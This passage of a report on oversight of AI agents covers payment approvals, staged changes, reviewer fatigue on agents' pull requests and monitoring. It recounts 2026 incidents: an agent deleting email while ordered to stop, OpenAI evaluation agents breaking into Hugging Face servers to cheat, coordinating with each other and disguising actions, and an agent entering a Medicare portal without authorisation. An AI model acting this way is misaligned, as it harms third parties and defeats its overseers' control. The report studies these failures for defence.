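| What the merchant checks | That the current cart matches the mandate | Also that the cart meets the buyer's conditions |

The buyer gives her approval on what AP2 calls a *Trusted Surface*, a screen that no language model may control. This is meant to stop an agent from showing her one cart and getting her signature for another. In one variant, the agent's provider signs on the buyer's behalf, and the merchant has to trust the provider's claim that she agreed.

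When the buyer is absent, the conditions she signed form an *open mandate*, a standing rule much narrower than those people wrote in Yan's experiment. Only the agent named in the mandate may use it, and AP2 recommends that it expire as soon as the task allows. The agent finds a suitable cart, signs the final mandates itself and presents them alongside the open ones. The merchant and the payment companies check the conditions with ordinary program code, so the agent can't persuade them to make an exception.

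AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives two examples. In one, the agent buys a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, a condition that is easy to check. In the other, it buys two concert tickets close to the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. A program can check the price limit, but somebody has to turn "close to the main stage" into a list of acceptable seats before the buyer signs.

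According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, a merchant that can't tell whether a cart meets a condition can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the final purchase. This is sensible for shoes, but tickets to a popular concert may sell out before she responds. Even then, missing the tickets is usually better than paying $1,000 for bad seats.

AP2 also forbids the agent from trying a second purchase under an open mandate unless it receives a rejection of the first. Otherwise it could buy the same shoes from several shops. This rule works only if the agent obeys it, though AP2 treats any agent as a potential attacker. The company that issues the payment credentials would enforce the rule better, since it has to verify the mandate each time.

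An open mandate with a price limit has no exact amount, so it fits poorly with dynamic linking. AP2 lets a card issuer or another party demand a further check through existing systems, such as the confirmation banks already request for some online card payments, but the buyer has to return to complete that check.

In a dispute, the signed mandates can show what the buyer approved and what each party received, but not that she read what she approved. AP2 doesn't settle who should bear the loss. Card payments don't routinely carry such information yet. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, the technical body for card payment standards, was developing a way for merchants, card issuers and networks to see what a consumer had authorised. EMVCo has published the framework as a draft and asked for feedback.

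### Holding a payment that someone has approved

A valid approval can still be a mistake. Suppose a fraudster emails the purchasing agent a convincing invoice with his own bank details, and the manager approves the payment. All the safeguards described so far would let the payment through, because she used her own phone and the amount and payee match what she saw.

UK banks normally have to credit such a payment to the payee's bank by the end of the next business day, under the regulation headed *Payment transactions to a payment account*. Since 30 October 2024, a bank that suspects fraud has been able to take up to 72 hours more, according to *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*, a summary by the law firm CMS, updated in March 2026. FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) counts the extra time as three days from the end of the first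 day after the order. If the manager approves the invoice on Monday, the usual deadline is the end of Tuesday, but the bank could hold the payment until the end of Friday.

The bank can use the extra time only if, by the end of the next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. FIN's *FCA updates payments and e-money Approach Document on “reasonable grounds”* says those grounds need an objective factual basis. The bank must also need the time to question the customer or another relevant party, and according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the delay may last no longer than necessary. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and is liable for any interest or charges she incurs because of it.

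The rule addresses *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a criminal deceives someone into approving a transfer. The FCA's *FG24/6* (2024), guidance for banks on how to use the delay, describes a significant rise in this fraud. The hold allows more time for a second opinion, and the bank may know things the manager doesn't, such as complaints from other customers about the same account.

The bank can't use this power to hold a payment when the agent has made a mistake without anyone being dishonest, such as misreading a genuine invoice and proposing to pay the wrong supplier. If a fraudster manipulated the agent with hidden instructions, the bank probably could hold the payment, as long as it had enough evidence in time.

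### Working in a copy

An agent doesn't have to wait for each approval if its changes take effect only after someone accepts them, which is called *staging*. The agent works in what looks like the real system, while the real one stays unchanged. At the end, a person either *commits* the changes, which applies them to the real system, or discards them all.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes staging for a coding agent's files. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 failure reports it covers. In 207 of the reports, an agent had caused harm or someone had demonstrated an attack. Among cases where the victim's recovery was known, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved some permanent loss. Public reports probably overrepresent disasters, so these percentages aren't the odds for an ordinary mistake. But 42% of cases involved harm outside the project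 folder, where a programmer's usual version history doesn't help.

The study's solution, YoloFS, is a filesystem that sits between the agent and the disk. The agent can edit, rename and delete files and immediately see the results, but YoloFS records the changes separately. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. When the task is finished, the user gets a list of everything the agent created, modified, deleted or renamed, and only the user can commit those changes.

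The user therefore reviews effects instead of commands. If a build script adds an attacker's key to the file that controls who can log in, the change appears in the final list under that file's name. The user can take as long as she likes to decide, since the agent has already done the work and the real files are safe.

In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agents left them in the staged copy for the user to find. The user might miss them in a long list, and a tired user can commit everything as easily as approve every prompt. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but interrupted the user less often with it.

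Staged changes can also go stale, like approvals. If a colleague edits a file on Tuesday and the user then commits the agent's version from Monday, one of them may lose work unless the software checks for conflicts. Nobody else can use the agent's results until the user commits them, which is a problem if the task is to repair a live website.

Staging can't undo the disclosure of a secret such as a password, and leaks of secrets made up 17% of the harm in the study's incidents and attacks. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files, which brings back synchronous approval for the accesses where it is most useful.

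A copy of the disk also protects only files. It can't recall an email or a bank transfer, or reverse the delivery that starts when an agent orders monitors. The company can return the monitors and ask for a refund, but that takes the supplier's cooperation. For actions like these, the closest equivalent to staging is to prepare everything and delay the last step. Email programs that offer to "undo" a message wait a few seconds before sending it, which gives the user a very short veto window. A drafts folder allows much more time. An agent can write 20 emails overnight, and the manager can delete any of them in the morning. If the agent has already sent them, she can only send corrections.

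## Hours of delay in reviewing agents' code

Programmers have long used *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that stay out of a project's main version until someone merges them. A pull request shows the *diff* (the lines the change would add and remove), usually with a description and automatic test results. A reviewer can approve the change, request corrections or just comment. Many projects don't allow a merge without an approval, which makes the pull request a form of asynchronous approval.

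An agent can start another task as soon as it has opened a pull request, so it loses little time waiting for review. But unlike an agent stopped at a permission prompt, it keeps adding to the review queue. An agent that finishes one pull request an hour and waits 13 hours for its first review will have opened 13 more by then. If they all build on the first and the reviewer rejects it, much of that work is wasted.

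A delay of a few hours gives the reviewer time to run the code, read the files around it and ask a colleague who uses the database, none of which she could do in an eight-second approval. Reviewers may not use the time this way.

### Longer waits and fewer comments

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents on popular public projects. They wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The comparisons below are between either the early and late halves of each person's reviews or the first and last tenths.

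| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews | Compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Reviews that requested corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% | Tenths |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | Tenths |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | Tenths |

The approval rates look low because more than half of the reviews only commented, without approving the change or requesting corrections.

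Reviews took three and a half times as long to arrive and contained 22% fewer comments. Reviewers probably didn't spend the extra hours reading. The delay runs from when the agent opens the pull request to when the reviewer submits a review, so it includes nights, meetings and work on other pull requests. A reviewer who cut her reading time from 20 minutes to ten would still show a longer delay if she started ten hours later. Yu and colleagues suspect a growing backlog, though they can't rule out a change in when agents open their pull requests.

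### Fatigue or justified trust

Yu and colleagues think the pattern fits approval fatigue better than justified trust. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments. They argue that if reviewers had simply learned that agents write good code, they would approve more but inspect just as closely.

That argument relies on comments to measure inspection, but reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss. If the code improved, reviewers would approve more and comment less even if they read every line as carefully as before. All four main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality.

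Other checks narrow the possible reasons why approval of agents' pull requests rose, but don't settle which is right. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, so easier changes are an unlikely explanation. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, but better agents would produce the same contrast. In a statistical model, approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against improving code as the whole explanation. The two are hard to separate, though, because reviewers gain experience as time passes. Over the period, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change.

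Both explanations could be true, and their effects could cancel out. Suppose 10% of an agent's pull requests contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of those. Then 4% of pull requests contain a serious error that reviewers miss. If a better agent makes half as many errors and reviewers who trust it catch only 30% of them, the figure falls to 3.5%. The project is then slightly safer, even though reviewers miss a much larger share of the errors. To learn which has happened, someone would have to trace approved pull requests to later defects or plant known errors in new ones.

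### Twice the output at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had AI coding tools with no spending limit, so the company is close to a best case.

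Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times the earlier figure. He et al. compared developers with colleagues in the same month and attributed only part of this increase, a rise of about 1.46 times, to adopting AI tools and using them more. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human's written comments fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of where the added work went:

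| What humans did | Per 100 earlier pull requests | Per 310 in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Didn't review | 11 | 99 |

People wrote more reviews with comments than before, but about nine times as many pull requests had no human review. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comments.

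He and colleagues also split the delay into stages. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests waited about 15% longer for a first human review than others by the same author in the same month. They then took about 20% longer to be merged or closed. The second stage includes waiting for corrections and further replies, so it still doesn't measure reading time alone.

A reviewer's queue grows steeply as she nears full capacity. The company avoided this mostly by sending fewer changes through human review. Before the growth in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human's comments took at least 63 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell because many more changes took the quicker routes.

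Reviewers may still scrutinize code written by agents. In He and colleagues' data, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents also drew more comments than human-written ones, although all five agents' changes merged faster on average. But practice varies widely, and *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

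Workload may matter more than who wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for pull requests with traceable AI use and to 46% for other pull requests. Carelessness about agents' code alone wouldn't explain the second fall. However, some of the other pull requests probably involved AI that left no trace, and longer changes lower the rate even if a reviewer writes as many comments as before.

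### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, changes that cancel earlier ones, declined slightly. That share should have risen if thinner review had let through much more bad code, because developers would have had to undo it. The merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, but it is a weak measure of quality when reviewers approve without comment.

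The revert figures are decent evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse. Thousands of changes went out with no human review, and if many had been obviously broken, that would probably have appeared in the data. For many routine changes, human comments may have prevented few problems, or automated reviewers may have replaced them adequately. He and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because automated review expanded as human review shrank.

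However, a rate can stay flat while the number of failures rises, and customers are affected by the number. By their estimates for April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. Counting reverts also misses problems that nobody has noticed and those that developers fix with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Pull requests that fix bugs grew faster than the total, to 2.6 times their earlier level. They may have fixed old bugs that developers now had time for, or new ones that AI had introduced. The company's issue tracker might have distinguished the two, but He and colleagues didn't have its data.

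The study also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon afterwards. Within a week, these developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code, but they were busier in general, and their likelihood of opening a new feature there rose by almost the same margin. The check doesn't cover fixes by anyone else or damage that takes months to appear, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

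A code base that nobody understands could pass all these tests for a long time. Bodkin and colleagues propose a different check for AI developers, in which independent auditors pick a piece of finished work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the developer would pause any release that depends on that work. The check is meant to detect a general loss of understanding rather than particular bugs. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. Nobody has tried this at a leading AI company yet.

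### Approval from outside the team

A company worried about weak review could add another approver. The best-known evidence on doing so predates coding agents and comes from DORA, a software delivery research programme that is now part of Google. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, draws on more than 23,000 survey responses gathered over four years from people at over 2,000 organisations. Teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, released software less often and took longer to deliver changes and to restore service after a failure. Their changes were no less likely to fail. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better.

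The result is plausible, since a board that meets weekly knows less about a change than a programmer who works alongside its author. But people reported their own team's performance, the researchers recruited partly by asking participants to pass the survey on, and nobody assigned approval processes at random. Organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to create boards. If a board brought an unusually high failure rate down to average, the survey would show no difference even though the board had helped. The survey also covered human-written changes, which arrived far more slowly than agents' changes do now.

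### Amazon's sign-offs and Amazon's policies

Amazon's retail website failed several times in early March 2026, once for nearly six hours. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, which relies on a Business Insider report, describes temporary "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers.

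Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, whose advice came from an outdated internal wiki, and none involved AI-written code. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an early version of a document for the meeting named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The accounts might be compatible if the extra checks apply to every change to critical systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In any case, the sign-off rule is a disputed report, not an established policy. Amazon does acknowledge that it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after an earlier incident with its coding tool Kiro.

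A rule requiring senior engineers to approve all AI-assisted changes would soon cover almost every change. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests at He and colleagues' company, so such a rule would have sent nearly all of them to its senior engineers, whose review load had presumably already grown. Limiting the rule to critical systems, as in the Business Insider account, would give those engineers a better chance of reading the changes they approve.

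Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues for automated permission policies instead of repeated human approval. Clubic, a French technology site, summarises his interview with The Register. One reason is approval fatigue, which he compares to hospital staff no longer reacting to alarms that are usually false. The other is that a bare refusal doesn't stop an agent from pursuing its goal. An agent that has to upgrade a database may treat deleting it as a reasonable step, and if someone says no, it looks for another way. Amazon got better results when it told the agent why the action was forbidden.

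Amazon's alternative combines fixed rules that forbid some actions, such as deleting entire servers, with narrower policies that limit what the agent may do on each task, based on what the user wants. Software outside the agent can check each action against these rules and policies before the action runs. Amazon sells a product that does this, so Brandwine isn't neutral. Clubic's summary also gives no error rates. The narrower policies depend on working out what the user intended, which is where Claude Code's classifier made most of its mistakes.

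Sign-offs and policies suit different decisions. Brandwine is mainly concerned with people who must answer several times a minute, a pace that a senior engineer can't keep up with. But an engineer who knows the pricing system might be able to tell whether a new way of calculating prices is correct, which can't be checked with a rule against deleting servers. Either approach could have helped in the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool. A senior colleague might have known the wiki was out of date. Amazon also says its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have, and limits can address that problem even if nobody spots the bad advice.

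### What the diff leaves out

A pull request contains the code an agent wrote, but not everything the agent did while writing it. Suppose an agent tests a new feature on the company's live database and deletes the finance team's table in the process. It then corrects the code and opens a pull request. However carefully a reviewer reads the diff hours later, she won't learn from it that the table is gone. Her approval controls only the merge, so it comes too late to prevent the deletion. The same applies if the agent read a password file or sent data to an outside service.

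Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about how they reviewed code and approved agents' actions. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of those who reviewed code less carefully. This difference could easily be due to chance.

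The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because it would include someone who routinely allows web access but studies every other request. The share of all respondents who often approved a given type of action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can be sensible. The figures are also self-reported, and Wu and colleagues had to discard many suspect responses, some of which may have come from bots.

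Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long developers had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to look less closely at requests, and they didn't compensate with more safeguards.

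People who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without checking them closely, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to examine, and recommend a similar preview of what each action will change.

They also recommend that teams log agents' actions and review the log alongside the code. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited those actions. In the database example, a log attached to the pull request wouldn't save the table, but the reviewer would learn from it that the table was gone while the company might still have a backup.

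## Incidents in which people intervened too late

A reviewer learns what an agent did only when she reads its log, and by then the agent may have done something worse. Three incidents from 2026 give some idea of the delays. An agent deleted its owner's email while she was telling it to stop. Agents at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

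| | Deleted email | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong action | By 23 February, exact time unknown | 11 July, 04:38 UTC | 18 June, between 18:00 and 19:00 UTC |
| Detection | During the deletions | Hugging Face: by 13 July. OpenAI: 19 July, 12:03 UTC | By 12 August |
| Stop | When the owner reached the computer, time unknown | Hugging Face cut access on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping its agents on 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Unknown |
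| Notification | Not needed, since the owner was watching | 20 July | 10 September |

These incidents can't show what share of such incidents after-the-fact review catches, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. According to The Decoder, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and ideally have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

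### Stop messages from a phone

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, spent weeks trying out an agent on a test inbox. She used OpenClaw, software that runs agents on the owner's own computer. The agent worked well, so she gave it her real inbox. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that Yue later called this a "rookie mistake".

Meta's safety director had told the agent to confirm before acting. A model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task reaches that limit, the software compresses the earlier text to make room. Her instruction was lost in this compression, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

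Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot of the conversation. The agent said it would trash all emails older than 15 February except those on its list to keep. Yue asked it what was going on and repeatedly tried to stop it from her phone. It kept deleting, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and ended its processes.

OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, though an AI wrote that summary. It's unclear how many minutes the deletions lasted or how many emails the director recovered. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so some may have been recoverable.

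A stop message works only if the agent reads it, understands it and complies. The agent may not read it until a batch of commands has finished, and the model that has to interpret it is already making the mistake. Ending the process doesn't depend on the model, because the operating system shuts the program down.

Another way to stop an agent from acting is to revoke its access to the account. The email provider enforces this, so the owner can often do it from a phone, although a digital key the agent already holds may keep working for a while. Yue had a reliable way to stop her agent, but she had to get to her computer to use it. At an invented rate of 100 deletions a minute, an owner who needs three minutes to reach the computer loses 300 emails, while one who cuts off the agent's access from her phone in ten seconds loses about 17.

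### Four warnings at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they attacked Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat.

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows that its staff had noticed problems well before the attack:

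| Date | What OpenAI staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to do both in June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Responders took it offline and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
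| 19 July | Internal accounts were behaving unusually | Responders began stopping the runs after five and a half hours |

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI had an alert and knew which evaluation had caused it. In the exposure formula's terms, the delay was in deciding, as at Knight Capital. Stopping that evaluation run might not have prevented the attack, which came from new runs in July, but a fuller investigation might have kept those runs from starting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some should have triggered an earlier response.

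At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, agents attacking Hugging Face obtained confidential data from one of its servers. Within 26 minutes they had posted working credentials where other agents could use them. By 16:07 they were running their own commands on a server, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Someone who read the logs once a day would have been too late to prevent the damage but could have limited it.

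Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI's report does not give the time when Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and said it had notified law enforcement. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

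On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had probably been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after. The attack had been over for a week by then, so stopping the agents could only protect OpenAI's own systems. Between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the runs, agents read 956 secrets stored there, such as passwords and digital keys, and created a new administrator account.

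The access that agents had created for themselves also remained after the runs stopped. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and responders shut down the last known version in that model's family on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### Thirty-four years of reading

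Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the best independent account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They didn't assess how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the times above depend on OpenAI's account.

About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. If each item had been a 20-word message, one person could have read them all in 97 hours. A team working in shifts could have kept up with the message board if they had known where to look and understood the agents' abbreviations.

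Nobody could have kept up with everything the agents did. Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, reading them at a normal pace would take about 34 years of full-time work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a reviewer would not have known beforehand which 1,300 transcripts mattered.

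The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to read most of the material. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of its mistakes took the investigators a while to discover. Once it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They still think a similar investigation would have been impossible in that time without AI.

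The records covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised. The disguised actions investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to find. A reviewer who relies on an agent's log has to be sure the agent can't alter it.

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own side. Its daily totals add up to 17,613 actions, according to Dubach. One person spending 30 seconds on each action would need about 147 hours to review them all.

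### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

The agent that got into the Medicare portal was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts the Medicare access between 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June (18 June in UTC). The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or other personal information.

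There is no sign that anyone stopped the agent, which presumably carried on until its task ended. OpenAI discovered the access only when the Hugging Face incident led it to search the records of billions of earlier runs. Its security team had documented the access internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later, so more than a third of the delay between the access and the notification came after detection.

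An OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal in June, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about it at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. The email went to a public inbox for security tips that staff checked once a day, and they saw it about 35 hours later. The agency began to verify the report after the weekend. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting, says the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Documents released on 23 November confirmed that the prime minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity officials heard about the incident nine days after the email.

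Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI explained that it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The agency could have started repairs with little more than the name of the affected page, though a detailed account would have been more useful. Until it heard from OpenAI, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it, and the agency couldn't check its own logs for signs that the agent had read more than OpenAI thought. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it connected them to the attack there, though Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit.

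### Watching the whole sequence

On 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, it also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes earlier problems with a model that can work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. But the public contest the model was working on called for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model spent an hour finding a way to post them there. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it.

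OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. This can reveal steps that look harmless individually but are harmful together, as in the earlier example of the supplier invoices. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user. She can inspect the work and let the model continue if it was a false alarm, so she has to approve only the sessions that the monitor stops.

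There is little published evidence that the monitor works. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases of model misbehavior and says the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. It does not report a catch rate, detection time or false-alarm rate, but says it is still tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. One missed command would have ended every process the model had permission to end. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran, for reasons unrelated to the monitor.

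OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that its current system, which also reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack in detail. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the attack and let the run continue, so another alert would have helped only if they had responded to it differently.

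The run on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, so OpenAI has changed what it expects responders to do. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying activity, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an agent can keep working for an hour after the monitor flags it. That is much shorter than the five and a half hours on 19 July, but the agents shared Hugging Face's credentials within 26 minutes. To prevent that, the monitor would have to react to earlier signs, such as unauthorised internet access. OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

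Pausing by default works only if false alarms are rare. Suppose a monitor watches 30,000 runs and wrongly flags one in 1,000. Responders would get 30 false alarms, which would take 15 hours to investigate at half an hour each. Tired responders might start dismissing alerts after a glance, just as users click through permission prompts.

In August OpenAI also paused training of its upcoming model Astra for two weeks, according to Alex Heath, a journalist whom thezvi quotes. A larger run for a future model was still on hold on 26 August. Chief executive Sam Altman told Heath that the company had moved a lot of computing power to its new monitoring systems. A pause like this gives engineers time to add safeguards, but it can't undo something an agent did in June.

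### Could anyone have said no beforehand?

Prior approval could almost certainly have saved Yue's email. Bulk deletion is an obvious action to require approval for, and she had asked the agent to get hers first. But that requirement was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, and the agent lost it. If her email software had required her approval for each bulk deletion, the loss wouldn't have mattered. She knew her inbox and would probably have refused to trash everything older than 15 February.

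The Medicare case is harder because the portal was a sensible place to look for spending figures, so a reviewer would probably have let the agent visit it. Requiring approval for every web request would have risked approval fatigue. A better time to ask for approval was after the agent failed to get non-public data from the other agency. A rule to stop and ask whenever a site refuses access wouldn't have required anyone to foresee an intrusion at Medicare, but it could produce a lot of requests, because websites refuse access for many trivial reasons.

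In the Hugging Face incident, any reviewer would have refused a request to break into another company's servers. But OpenAI had no reason to build an approval prompt for something it believed its agents couldn't do, and the agents did not need to ask. One agent hesitated because it recognised that its plan was probably unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission, which shows why an approval gate has to check who is answering.

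An automated reviewer doesn't need a list of expected attacks if it checks every action that requires extra permissions. OpenAI ran preliminary tests of Auto-review, its reviewer for coding agents, on some recordings of the incident. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording. But the recordings all came from a known attack, so the tests don't show how often it would interrupt harmless evaluations.

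People at OpenAI had time to consider two important decisions, letting the run continue on 27 June and resuming the evaluations on 7 July. They could have decided differently without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. By 7 July they knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, which was reason enough to keep the evaluations off until someone worked out what the agents were doing. But the leaders handling the response didn't know about the message board, which another team had seen six weeks earlier.

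## What the EU AI Act and other rules require

At OpenAI, people had the power to stop the evaluations but lacked some of the information that might have led them to do so. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people overseeing AI systems it classes as *high-risk* have both the power to stop them and the information to decide whether to. These include systems that screen job applicants, score people's credit or keep a water supply safe, as well as AI safety components in products such as lifts.

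Most of the systems in the earlier sections fall outside this category. Military systems are exempt, trading programs and ordinary coding agents aren't on the list, and cars mostly come under their own safety rules. But an agent that rejects job applicants would normally be high-risk, even if a coding agent built on the same model wouldn't be.

### Article 14, clause by clause

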